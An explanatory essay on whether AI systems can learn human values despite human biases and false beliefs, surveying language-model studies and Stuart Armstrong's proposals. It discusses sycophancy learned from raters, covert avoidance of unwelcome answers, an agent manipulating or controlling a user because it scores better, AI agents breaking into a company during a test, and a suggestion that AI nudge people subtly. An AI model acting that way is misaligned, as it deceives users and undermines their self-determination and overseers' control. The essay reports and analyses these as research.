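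In an online debate about AI alignment, one participant took the optimistic case further, arguing that a learning system can easily pick up human values and connect them to its decisions, so an AI would become aligned before it became capable enough to destroy civilisation. Another participant replied that the examples in this argument showed systems evaluating things morally, not caring about them. For example, Ana's assistant could write an excellent essay on temptation and still bring her a doughnut every day, because its training rewarded it for whatever she accepted. To find out whether a concept guides a model, researchers need to look at what the model does when a task depends on the concept, as well as what it can explain.

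### Predicting people who choose badly

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five language models to predict which of two gambles people would pick, and compared the predictions with people's actual choices in 9,831 such problems. In an invented example, someone can have $30 for certain or a 50% chance of $70. The second option has the higher expected value, $35, but many people would take the $30.

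| Who chose or predicted | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus, reasoning first | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 0.57 | 0.46 |

When the models reasoned before answering, they predicted people's choices somewhat better, but their predictions also followed expected value far more closely than people's choices do. The results were similar when Liu and colleagues asked the models what proportion of people would pick each gamble. When they told GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to the human participants' choices.

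The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 doesn't measure how biased people are. For example, someone who needs $30 for tonight's rent has a good reason to refuse the gamble. The results show that the models' assumptions about people were wrong, but they don't show which of the mispredicted choices were mistakes.

The study also tested how models infer preferences from choices, the step that matters most to a value learner. The models compared 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking one sweet when the alternative was two others together suggests a stronger liking than taking it when there was no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier experiment, and at 0.95 with a calculation that treats the chooser as nearly rational. When electric shocks replaced the sweets,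 the task became harder and people strayed further from the calculation. GPT-4o then agreed more closely with people (0.87) than with the best of the rational models (0.74).

GPT-4o interpreted choices very much as people do, which the optimistic case predicts. But psychologists have found that people expect others to be more rational than they are, and a model that learns from human writing may learn the same expectation. An assistant that shares it will mistake some errors for preferences. The experiment can't show how often, because there was no sign of temptation or a false belief in any of the 47 choices. The walks past the doughnut shop that Evans and colleagues showed to people would be a harder test.

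Liu and colleagues ran the preference task in April and May 2024, and no one appears to have repeated their study on 2026 models. The closest study is *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), in which GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and smaller versions of both predicted people's decisions from the conversations that preceded them. When the prompt most strongly emphasized being human-like, the models predicted strong biases where the human experiments had found none. With more neutral prompts, their precision reached 1.0, meaning that they predicted no biases that were absent in people, though precision doesn't count the biases they missed. Depending on the instructions, these models could overestimate human bias, whereas GPT-4o had underestimated it.

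An assistant could also predict Ana by working out what it would choose in her place. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested how closely models' own choices resemble people's. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4, chose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Before each choice, the models read a description of a setting that tends to make people think of the purchase as either a treat or a practical matter. A jar of jam might seem like a luxury in an organic farm shop and a staple in a convenience store. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium version when the setting suggested a treat, and people shift in the same direction.

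The models made choices like people's, but usually not for the same reasons. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues used, people switch to the expensive jam because the setting makes them care more about quality and less about price. The researchers could measure these changes in ten of the models, and only 26% of the model-setting combinations showed both. An assistant that relied on its own reactions might predict that Ana will buy the expensive jam without being able to tell whether she wanted better jam or the shop swayed her. This conclusion assumes that the theory is right about people. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect of the setting.

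*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a measurable anchoring effect in all ten models it covers, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An assistant that is supposed to correct for Ana's anchoring may therefore have the same bias.

### Knowing that something is a bias

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found that two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, showed more loss aversion when given summaries of research that reported more of it, even though the research described it as a bias. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The summaries put the weight on losses at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times the weight on gains, and the models then decided whether to accept a series of bets on coin tosses. Someone with a weight of 1.96 would refuse a toss that wins $6 or loses $5, because the loss feels like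 $9.80, while someone with a weight of 1.07 would accept it, because the loss feels like $5.35.

This looks like a concept that a model understands but isn't guided by. However, the prompt's instruction to use only the information provided could easily be taken to mean that the models should choose as the people in the research had. The experiment shows that calling a behaviour a bias was not enough to stop the models from copying it, but it doesn't show what they would do if clearly instructed to avoid it.

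Another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments is closer to value learning. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, and so on. Anyone who wants more money would make these choices, so the choices don't show that people like Tenits better. The models nevertheless found payments in Tenits more attractive, as though they had inferred a general preference and adopted it. An assistant that reasoned this way about Ana would conclude that she prefers salad after seeing her take a large salad over a small doughnut.

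Language models had to apply the concept of bias for a practical purpose in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, where they judged which ratings were unreliable. The method sets the weight of each rating to

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where D is the judge's estimate of the probability that the rating reflects a bias, θ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply the weight falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a rating that the judge thinks is 90% likely to be biased gets a weight of about 0.02, and one that it thinks is 10% likely gets about 0.98.

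GPT-5.2 Thinking judged answers in a small dataset, and the much weaker Mistral 7B judged answers in a large one. The questions were like the Linda problem, which describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people pick the second, which can't be more likely than the first. Although simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four, a model trained with the adjusted weights became less likely to choose such answers.

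Current models can apply the concept of bias well enough to be useful, at least where logic or probability settles the answer. For some kinds of bias, however, their judgements were systematically backwards, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find these cases and reverse them. Anyone can check the right answer to the Linda problem. But correcting the same error about Tom's choice between the party and the housework would require labelled examples of which such choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that.

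### What the user believes

Tests of whether models understand what people know are easier to score, because someone either holds a belief or doesn't. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. A larger version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks whether they believe X. The right answer is always yes, even if X is false.

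*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a Nature Asia press release on the study, reports that models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The models tended to correct the user's facts instead. In Stanford's interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), co-author James Zou gave the example of a user who tells ChatGPT they believe that people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth.

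If Ana says she believes the salad bar is shut, the most useful reply is that it's open. But if the assistant fails to register that she believed it was shut, it may wrongly take yesterday's doughnut as evidence that she prefers doughnuts. The same study suggests, however, that newer models do have the concept of false belief. Their accuracy on other people's beliefs ("Mary believes that…") was only 1.6% lower when the belief was false, compared with 15.5% lower for older models.

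To find the cause, Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the first-person task to ten open-weight models, including the 2026 model Qwen 3.5, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but it reversed with "I seriously doubt", where the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. The five largest models also did well when the user was 80% confident of something false, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when the user was 100% confident.

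In 43% of a sample of answers, the models' reasoning included a check of whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, only 25% of these answers were right, compared with 76% of the rest. The researchers then added an instruction about fact-checking to test whether fact-checking caused the errors.

| How the user expressed the belief | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking allowed | Fact-checking forbidden |
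| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

The figures are the models' accuracy on false claims. A one-sentence instruction corrected a large share of the errors, so Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can recognise the user's belief but confuse the task with a different one. This is good evidence for the distinction between having a concept and being guided by it, and it shows that a short instruction can narrow the gap. However, the same instruction could stop a model from correcting people who need it. About a fifth of the answers were still wrong, and more than a third were wrong for "vaguely remember".

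In these tests, the user states the belief. A value learner usually has to infer what someone knows from what that person saw and heard, and test results for this kind of inference conflict. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), GPT-5 had to predict where a character would look for an object that was not where the character believed it was. It assigned a probability of about 100% to the place where the character believed the object was. Human adults did worse, raising their estimate for the true location by 11 points when they knew it themselves.

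In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026), GPT-5 with little reasoning scored 0.57 at predicting what characters would do given what they knew. People scored 0.92, and most models were close to guessing. Longer reasoning didn't clearly help. *OmniToM* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5, list what each character in a story believed. The models scored between 56% and 75% at identifying whether a character had access to a piece of knowledge. Some models answered every question about a story's outcome correctly but still recorded that a character knew of an event that had happened while that character was absent.

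This may be because puzzles about moved objects are common in psychology writing, so models have seen many of them, whereas tracking who knows what through an unfamiliar story is a different skill. *OmniToM* also suggests that a model can correctly predict someone's action from a wrong account of what they knew. That would be a serious fault in a value learner, which needs an accurate account of what the person knew to interpret the action. It is unclear how the leading models of late 2026 would do, because Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models and nobody appears to have repeated the full Suzgun study on the leading closed models of 2026.

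### When raters reward the wrong thing

Developers usually train a language model further on people's ratings, and this can teach it to give answers that conflict with what it has already learned. Suppose that 70 out of 100 raters believe the myth about the brain, and that each rater prefers whichever of two answers agrees with them. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, the system learns a reward for repeating the myth that is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, higher than the reward for correcting it. The model may still be able to explain why the myth is false, but training has taught it that agreeing with raters brings more reward. Researchers call the resulting habit of telling people what they want to hear sycophancy. Raters' biases can have the same effect as their ignorance, for instance if they prefer an answer because it flatters them. Errors also arise when raters see only part of the work,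 as in the study by Lang and colleagues.

The raters may not be the only source of bias. Preference models learn to predict people's ratings and then stand in for people during training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly superficial features of an answer correlated with a preference for it. The average correlation was +0.36 for the trained preference models and −0.12 for people, so the models favoured features that people slightly disliked. Even a perfect account of the raters' biases wouldn't have revealed this, because the preference models had added a bias of their own. The study does not establish how much of this bias remains in a finished assistant.

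Finished models show signs of a related behavior. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gave 20 language models forced choices between tasks and had them carry out their choices. The models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, even when that answer would have helped. The paper calls this covert sycophancy. A user who checked the answers for flattery would miss it, because the model gives neither the unwelcome answer nor a false one. The behavior resembles that of the assistant that doesn't ask Ana about an inconvenient wish, though it may have a different cause. The experiment shows a consistent tendency but doesn't establish that training on ratings produced it.

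### What developers tell their models to serve

The documents in which developers set out what they want from their models also rely heavily on concepts that the models have learned from human text. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to consider a person's long-term wellbeing as well as the immediate request. It accepts that people may come to rely on Claude, but gives much weight to whether they would endorse this on reflection. It doesn't define words such as "good" and "ethical", and explains that Anthropic generally uses them to mean whatever they ordinarily mean. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, includes a rule against sycophancy on the grounds that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them.

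Unlike the chocolate-bar agent, a model that uses words in their ordinary meanings has no loose definition to exploit, but those meanings don't settle whether Tom's party was a mistake. The documents' appeal to reflection is a version of the standard of later judgement, so a model that follows them faithfully still has to decide which of Tom's judgements counts.

### The small, pale fellow

In 2026, Stuart Armstrong argued that this reliance on learned concepts is least safe for values. An AI can test its factual concepts against the world. If "money" or "human" doesn't help it predict events, it can revise the concept or drop it and model atoms instead. It can't test its values this way, and people wouldn't want it to drop "human" from them. He therefore expects a powerful AI to become good at facts with enough data, but sees no similar pressure on it to extend human values correctly to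 situations nobody has met before. He wants designers to build in an explicit method for doing this. He called an earlier form of this idea concept extrapolation.

The contrast is sound for bias but weaker for knowledge, because the question of what Ana believed about the salad bar has a factual answer. Even with bias, people can partly correct an AI by objecting to what it does.

Armstrong thinks language models are already good at weighing concepts once someone has described a situation. He thinks they are weaker at noticing that a situation is unusual and choosing the right concepts to describe it. A loving relationship can sound like slavery if the description leaves out what is central to it. Tom's assistant has the same difficulty, because "he broke a promise to go drinking" and "he kept up an old friendship" could describe the same Friday.

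Armstrong illustrated this with an informal test of Claude Fable 5, adapted from an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes produces a plucked chicken. In the test, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't really human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that it would be wrong to exclude him. Claude agreed with the objection. It recognised the original story and even remarked that the first listener would have done better to find a plucked bird, but it never considered that he might be holding one.

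One answer to one prompt is very weak evidence. Armstrong didn't report how often Claude makes this error, or whether people who read the same words do any better. Many would surely picture a man, since "fellow" and "him" suggest one. Armstrong accepts that the prompt was misleading but says he intended this, because future systems will be given descriptions that are wrong by accident or by design. That is a fair reason to run such a test, but it would need many prompts and a human comparison group.

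A commenter objected that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on, so a system that could see the scene would have no trouble. Armstrong agreed that a good scene describer would solve this particular puzzle, but expected it to fail somewhere else, as self-driving cars do in new situations, where they need human oversight. He admitted that the record can be read as support both by those who expect steady progress, because each failure disappears, and by those who suspect a deeper flaw, because new failures keep appearing.

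The same commenter also worried that a model may learn human concepts well from text and then acquire other goals when developers train it to succeed at tasks. The commenter cited the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in 2026. If acquiring other goals in training is the main danger, better concepts won't remove it. Another commenter made the related point that an AI's skills can carry over to new situations even if its values don't, and Armstrong agreed.

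The systematic tests are better evidence than Armstrong's anecdote for part of his argument, that models depend heavily on how someone describes a situation. Nguyen and Salim showed across thousands of questions that changing a verb can alter whether a model recognises a belief, and Sun and colleagues showed that a few words about a shop can change what a model buys. But one instruction repaired many of the errors about belief, which is evidence against a fixed inability, at least in simple cases. Researchers who have marked models' judgements of bias as right or wrong have used problems with agreed answers, such as Linda's. Models' judgements of cases like Tom's remain largely untested, because researchers would first have to agree on the right answer.

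## Which added assumptions would let the agent recognise a bias?

The agent can't judge whether Tom's party was a mistake just by observing him. It also needs normative assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

In the chocolate auction, a buyer biased by numbers and one who enjoys naming prices near them make the same bids, so the bids leave the agent's odds where they were:

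odds after = odds before × P(bids | bias) / P(bids | enjoyment) = odds before × 1

The agent's conclusion about bias comes entirely from the odds its designers start it with. If they start it at 99 to 1 in favour of bias, it will still be at 99 to 1 after a thousand bids, and if they start it at 1 to 99, it will stay there too.

Designers could write such assumptions, for instance by listing biases that psychologists have named. A more systematic option is resource rationality, the theory that many apparent errors are the best use of limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this theory could explain many biases as behaviour that made sense in the environments where people evolved, and could suggest which planners are likely. But they think it would be extremely difficult to apply. It also assumes that people's goals roughly match evolution's, when in fact those goals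 differ.

An agent could also learn from labelled examples. Shah and colleagues gave their system the true rewards behind 7,000 demonstrations. With real people, someone has to provide the labels, so the agent takes on that person's normative assumptions. Armstrong prefers to start from how people ordinarily interpret each other, and he has tried several ways to make this usable by an agent.

### The wheel and the nuts

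Armstrong compares two cases in which a viewer watches a film scene and is then asked what they would pay for a bar of chocolate. In the first, a character wonders what to pay for the bar and spins a wheel, which lands on £0.01 or £100. The viewer offers £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In the second, a character eats the bar and the scene shows whether it contains nuts. The viewer offers £1 for the plain bar and £3 for the nutty one. The price differs by £2 in both cases, but most people would call the wheel's influence a bias and a liking for nuts a taste.

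To capture this difference, Armstrong imagines that the person has two inner parts, a modeller and an assessor, which both receive the film and the question. The modeller picks out the variables that matter and passes them to the assessor, which returns a price for the modeller to announce. After the nut film, the modeller passes on the question and whether the bar has nuts. After the wheel film, it passes on only the question, but the wheel still changes the price because the assessor also receives the film directly.

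Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that variables the modeller doesn't pass on are irrelevant to the person's reward function. Under this assumption, the wheel's effect on the price is a bias because it didn't go through the modeller, while the effect of the nuts probably reflects a preference.

He also describes an inhuman agent that offers exactly the same prices, but whose modeller passes on the wheel's number and leaves out the nuts.

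| | Wheel film | Nut film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price offered by either agent | £1 or £3 | £1 or £3 |
| What the human-like modeller passes on | the question | the question and the nuts |
| Verdict on the human-like agent | bias | taste |
| What the inhuman modeller passes on | the question and the number | the question |
| Verdict on the inhuman agent | taste | bias |

Armstrong accepts both verdicts on the inhuman agent, but says that nobody would mistake it for a person. People model themselves and each other in very similar ways. Most people agree, for example, that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. He therefore adds the assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about the other person's actual preferences and rationality.

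The example works partly because Armstrong gave the human-like agent a structure that fits his own intuitions. He acknowledges that researchers often choose scenarios and adjust their models in this way until the agent looks human. He sees nothing wrong with it as long as they admit they are projecting their own judgements onto the agent.

An earlier version of the idea depends even more visibly on how someone labels the parts. A person hears a random number n and then names a price for an object X:

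price = ¾ × V(X) + ¼ × n

A person who values an object at £8 offers £11 after hearing the random number 20 and £26 after hearing 80. One internal process tracks how much they need the object, another compares it with similar objects, and a third registers how they feel on seeing it. The number is irrelevant to need and comparison, so its influence there looks like an error. If it acts through the feelings, the person might conceivably enjoy its effect. But swapping the labels "comparison" and "feeling" would change whether the influence looks like an error, even though the person stayed the same.

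Armstrong would decide how to label each part by checking what it does in other situations, such as whether it always retrieves memories of similar objects. A commenter thought that varying the inputs would reveal any such difference in behaviour without looking inside the algorithm. Armstrong agreed for algorithms this tidy, but expected the method to be much harder to use on a real brain, with its messy connections. He thought brain scans might help there. He offers no evidence that brains contain a modeller and an assessor.

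### When a person's model of themselves decides

In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, Armstrong looks for a less arbitrary rule. People who make long-term plans need a model of themselves to predict their own behaviour. Suppose a buyer expects to pay exactly what the chocolate is worth to her and doesn't consider that a random number might affect her. Armstrong proposes that her self-model may be right about what she values, even though it is wrong about what she will do. If so, her reward function is the one in her self-model, and the number's influence is a bias.

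This version relies on her not knowing that numbers sway her. If she knew, an accurate self-model would include their influence, and the agent would need to know whether she approved of it. Armstrong's next example addresses this by letting her stop her later self from seeing the number. If she does this whenever she is aware of the effect, and only then, it is reasonable to conclude that she opposes the influence. Beth's detour round the doughnut shop is similar evidence that she regards her craving as a weakness.

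Even so, the agent has to assume that a person's earlier preferences override her later ones. Someone may avoid pet shops because she knows she would come home with a puppy. She could be protecting herself from an impulse, or depriving herself of something she would love.

Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025, *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*) gave 727 people tasks that induced 11 well-known biases, including anchoring, then asked them whether and how each bias had affected them. Across the tasks, their reports correlated with the actual effects at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many participants were almost perfectly aware of the effects. Correlations of that size account for only about 9% to 20% of the variation, so the reports contain useful information but would often mislead an agent that relied on them alone.

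In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices between options with several features, such as homes to rent. They asked people how they had chosen, used a computational model to infer the process from the choices, and compared the two. People described how they had chosen more accurately than informed observers did. This favours self-models over other people's interpretations, at least for choices of this kind.

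Self-reports also call for caution. People often rate themselves as less susceptible to common biases than others are, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tried to explain it in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. People can also know about an influence without disapproving of it. For example, a buyer may correctly report that she paid more because the seller was charming, and be glad that she did.

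A commenter on Armstrong's proposal described a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether it gives him what he really values. The drug feels the same each time, but he revises his answer in response to introspection, arguments and brain scans, and he can't know when he has finished examining the question. An AI could continue the examination for him, but it might never reach a stable answer, or there might not be one. Armstrong thought that such questions have no determinate answer in principle, though people can often make good judgements in practice. He also connected the case to rigging, since an agent that can influence the philosopher's thinking can influence which answer it learns.

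### How far people agree about mistakes

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong bases his hopes on how widely people agree about irrationality. He considers three things that could change what someone pays for chocolate: a number they have just heard, a rude seller, and the taste. He expects nearly everyone to call the number a bias and the taste a preference. The seller's rudeness is more debatable, because manners don't affect the chocolate but do matter in dealings between people. He did not run a survey to test these predictions.

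In *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025) studied 2,130 people in English-speaking Western samples and 697 in China. They found broad agreement on a distinction between two forms of careful judgement. People associated "rational" judgement with rules and usefulness, and "reasonable" judgement with context and concern for others. They wanted rational people in roles with well-defined tasks and reasonable people in roles that call for interpretation. In earlier experiments, people who divided money between themselves and someone else described keeping more of it as rational and sharing it fairly as reasonable. *Folk standards of sound judgment* reports the same distinction across five of the most widely spoken languages and suggests that people who appear irrational may be trying to be reasonable.

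So an agent could learn exactly how people judge each other and still be unsure about Tom. People who are asked whether he acted rationally might consider only how much he enjoyed the party, while those asked whether he acted reasonably might think first of his flatmate. A clear majority could answer yes to one question and no to the other.

Lawyers also rely on ordinary ideas of what is reasonable. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a hypothesis by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia that people's idea of a reasonable amount falls between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. Someone who thinks building projects typically run eight weeks late and ideally finish on time might call a four-week delay reasonable. An agent that learned from such judgements would become more tolerant of a mistake as it became more common. The same paper cites scholars who suggest that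 men and women may differ over whether a mistake about sexual consent was reasonable, and that Black and white people may differ over police stops.

People who agree in their judgements can also share a bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people judge a surgeon's decision to operate as more reasonable when they know the operation succeeded than when they know it failed. An agent that treated these judgements as evidence about the surgeon would take a lucky outcome as a sign that the surgeon had reasoned well.

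A more direct test would ask people whether textbook biases are mistakes. According to Grantome, a project at the University of California San Diego set out to do this for several effects, including the influence of wording and default options. It would also test whether participants changed their minds after reading arguments for and against the usual verdict. The project's summary contains no results, but it says that experts often disagree about what is rational.

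In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that attributing preferences to someone is a way of interpreting them. He doesn't think shared judgements reveal an independent fact. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described an "intentional stance", in which we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The purpose of Armstrong's preference stance is instead to work out what someone wants so that it can be satisfied. People find this stance natural because they use the same empathy to predict what others will do and to judge what they want. An AI could predict people without this empathy, so Armstrong wants designers to build in the human way of interpreting people.

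The commenter Veedrac objected that preferring a happy life to one of pure agony is a fact about a person, and compared preferences to temperature. Anyone can invent a scale on which hotter things get lower numbers, but some things are still hotter than others. Veedrac argued that the many reward functions that fit a person's behaviour are likewise different ways of measuring something real. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not see any specific set of preferences, but that it is enough for people to define their preferences through empathy and self-reflection.

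Veedrac's objection is most convincing for agony, which an observer who understood the brain might recognise as bad without sharing any human intuitions. Everyday cases are harder. Tom might feel good at the party and also feel good about keeping his promise, so knowing which states feel good wouldn't tell the agent which choice was a mistake. If the agent had only a number for how a state felt, it would also have to find out which end of the scale was good, just as it would with an unlabelled thermometer.

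### A correct verdict can still invite control

An agent that could recognise biases might still use that ability in ways people would hate. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, an agent overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves that function badly. Manipulative adverts are a mild example. To detect an override, the agent has to assume that what people do under manipulation doesn't show what they value.

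Suppose an agent is 99% sure of this, and that Ana's life will be worth 10 by her present values if the agent leaves her alone. It could instead manipulate her into wanting something easy to supply. That would be worth 20 if her new wants were her real values, and 9.95 if her real values were unchanged (the figures are invented). Manipulating her has an expected value of

0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 9.95 ≈ 10.05

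This is slightly more than 10, so the agent manipulates her even though it is almost certain that this is wrong.

Even with complete certainty, the agent could raise its score by taking control and making Ana act rationally if her choices sometimes fall short of her values. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their definitions don't capture mental integrity or self-determination. An assistant that correctly identified her doughnuts as a temptation would therefore need a separate reason to leave the choice to her.

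### Combining preferences into one function

Armstrong's research agenda for synthesising a person's preferences gives their self-model a larger role. He gave it at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches. The agenda starts with partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in one respect, as in "I wish I were rich rather than poor". They exist in people's mental models, so the theorem about behaviour doesn't rule out finding them. Armstrong says explicitly that treating them as a person's real preferences is a normative assumption.

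At any moment, a person has only a few such comparisons in mind. The agent infers the rest from how the person would answer short hypothetical questions that don't put them in an unusual state of mind. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, weights them, and adds them up into one utility function. Meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences) can change the weights.

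Suppose Ana's craving for a doughnut has a weight of 3 and her wish to eat healthily has a weight of 2. On those weights, she gets the doughnut. But she also wishes she didn't crave sugar. If this meta-preference halves the craving's weight to 1.5, she gets a salad instead. If it reduces the weight by only a tenth, to 2.7, she still gets the doughnut. Her own attitude determines how much the craving counts, so the agent never has to classify it as entirely a bias or entirely a value. The agent does have to measure the weights, though, and a small error could reverse the result.

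The agenda treats false beliefs differently. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected. If they were deluded about this, the agent would steer them away from the relationship but keep happiness and respect as goals. It would not correct bad values in the same way, so a cruel person would get a cruel utility function unless they also wished to be kinder.

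The method is harder to apply in unfamiliar situations. Someone who wants "natural" products may care about health, tradition and avoiding pollution, which usually go together. If new technology means they no longer do, the agenda relies on those underlying concerns. It also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as what people should do if plants were conscious. The lower weight is cautious, but the designer chooses it, and Armstrong acknowledges that the person may feel very strongly about those situations.

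A critic asked how an agent could extend a wish for more happy experiences to every possible physical system, when nobody knows how to tell which systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. He also expected people to object when a machine told them what they really wanted. He suggested involving them in the process, and thought that if the result seemed safe enough, designers might even want the AI to nudge people subtly towards accepting it. A commenter warned that people who discovered the nudging would trust the AI less. Such nudging also comes close to the manipulation that Armstrong's work on rigging was meant to prevent.

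In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applied the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, which made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine them.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, liked the agenda more than most proposals but thought it specified too much by hand. He expected value learning to resemble image recognition, where large models with more computing power did better than features researchers had designed themselves. He compared the agenda to a blueprint for a dam by engineers who don't yet know how water and concrete behave. He was also wary of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI followed them.

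But Steiner didn't think designers could just train a large model to predict people. He argued that, with enough resources, such a model would describe people at a lower level than the level at which they have values. Someone who wants to stay healthy might welcome a mechanical heart, but an agent that had recorded her wish as a particular state of her organs would refuse to give her one. A commenter replied that human brains also encode concepts differently from one another, yet people can learn a foreigner's values, so better generalisation might be all that AI needs. Steiner answered that people who agree about everyday cases can reach very different conclusions about strange ones.

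Results from language models partly support Steiner's preference for large models. GPT-4o ranked choices between sweets much as people do, although nobody built a modeller or an assessor into it. His warning concerns much more powerful predictors, so the success of current models doesn't refute it.

### Models trained on millions of choices

Researchers now fit general models of human choice to enormous collections of experiments. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, trained a model called CORE on 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments. It reads a transcript of everything a participant saw and did, then predicts the next button press. Its main component is a layered memory that stores surprises instead of raw experience. Roughly, at each step:

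new memory = forgetting factor × old memory + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the difference between the input and what the model predicted from memory. The forgetting factor and learning rate depend on the context. CORE predicted new choices better than Centaur, a much larger language model trained on human behaviour, in 47 of 62 studies. When run as a simulated participant, CORE also reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original experiments. It did worst on language and social judgement, probably because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. The effects it missed include a shift in shoppers' preference towards quality over price when an inferior third option was available.

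CORE can help an agent predict people's behaviour, and its parts are easier to interpret than those of most large models, but none of those parts represents a person's reward function. A designer could switch off forgetting and see how the model's choices changed, much as some economists reset a bias to zero to recover a preference. But the designer couldn't tell from the choices alone whether the altered model was closer to what the person values. When Binz and Schulz removed forgetting, the model reproduced only 42 of the effects. This shows that forgetting helps explain behaviour, but not that it is a mistake.

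The way researchers train these models leaves the same gap. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people and trains models only to predict their responses. *BehaviorBench* (2026) notes that most existing tests of such models also measure only how well they predict behaviour. It represents behaviour as a probability that depends on the person's characteristics, the context, and relevant knowledge about behaviour. In Armstrong's example, the wheel and the nuts are both part of the context, so a model could predict every price correctly without being trained to treat the two differently.

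Some newer models are also designed to measure the psychology behind people's choices. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, which learns from personal blogs, psychological questionnaires, everyday choices and controlled experiments, and covers 109 psychological constructs. If such a model could measure impulsiveness, it could help an assistant estimate how likely Ana is to give in to temptation. But two people with the same score may feel differently about their impulses. One may enjoy being spontaneous, for example. To identify a bias, the assistant would still need an assumption about which influences on Ana's choices are irrelevant to what she values, such as Armstrong's rule about the modeller or a rule that her own disapproval determines what counts as a bias.

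## Can the agent ask people what they mean, or do without the definitions?

Designers who can't decide which influences on Ana's choices are biases could have her assistant assign a probability to each interpretation and ask her whenever her answer might change what it does. They could instead give the agent a task that doesn't require a full account of anyone's values. Both approaches reduce how much the agent has to assume about bias and knowledge, but some assumptions remain.

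### What a question is worth

Suppose Ana often shops online after midnight, and her assistant can block the payments. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this spending is a bias and a 40% chance that it is something she values. Blocking is worth 10 if the spending is a bias and −20 if it isn't, and doing nothing is worth 0 (the figures are invented). Blocking without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

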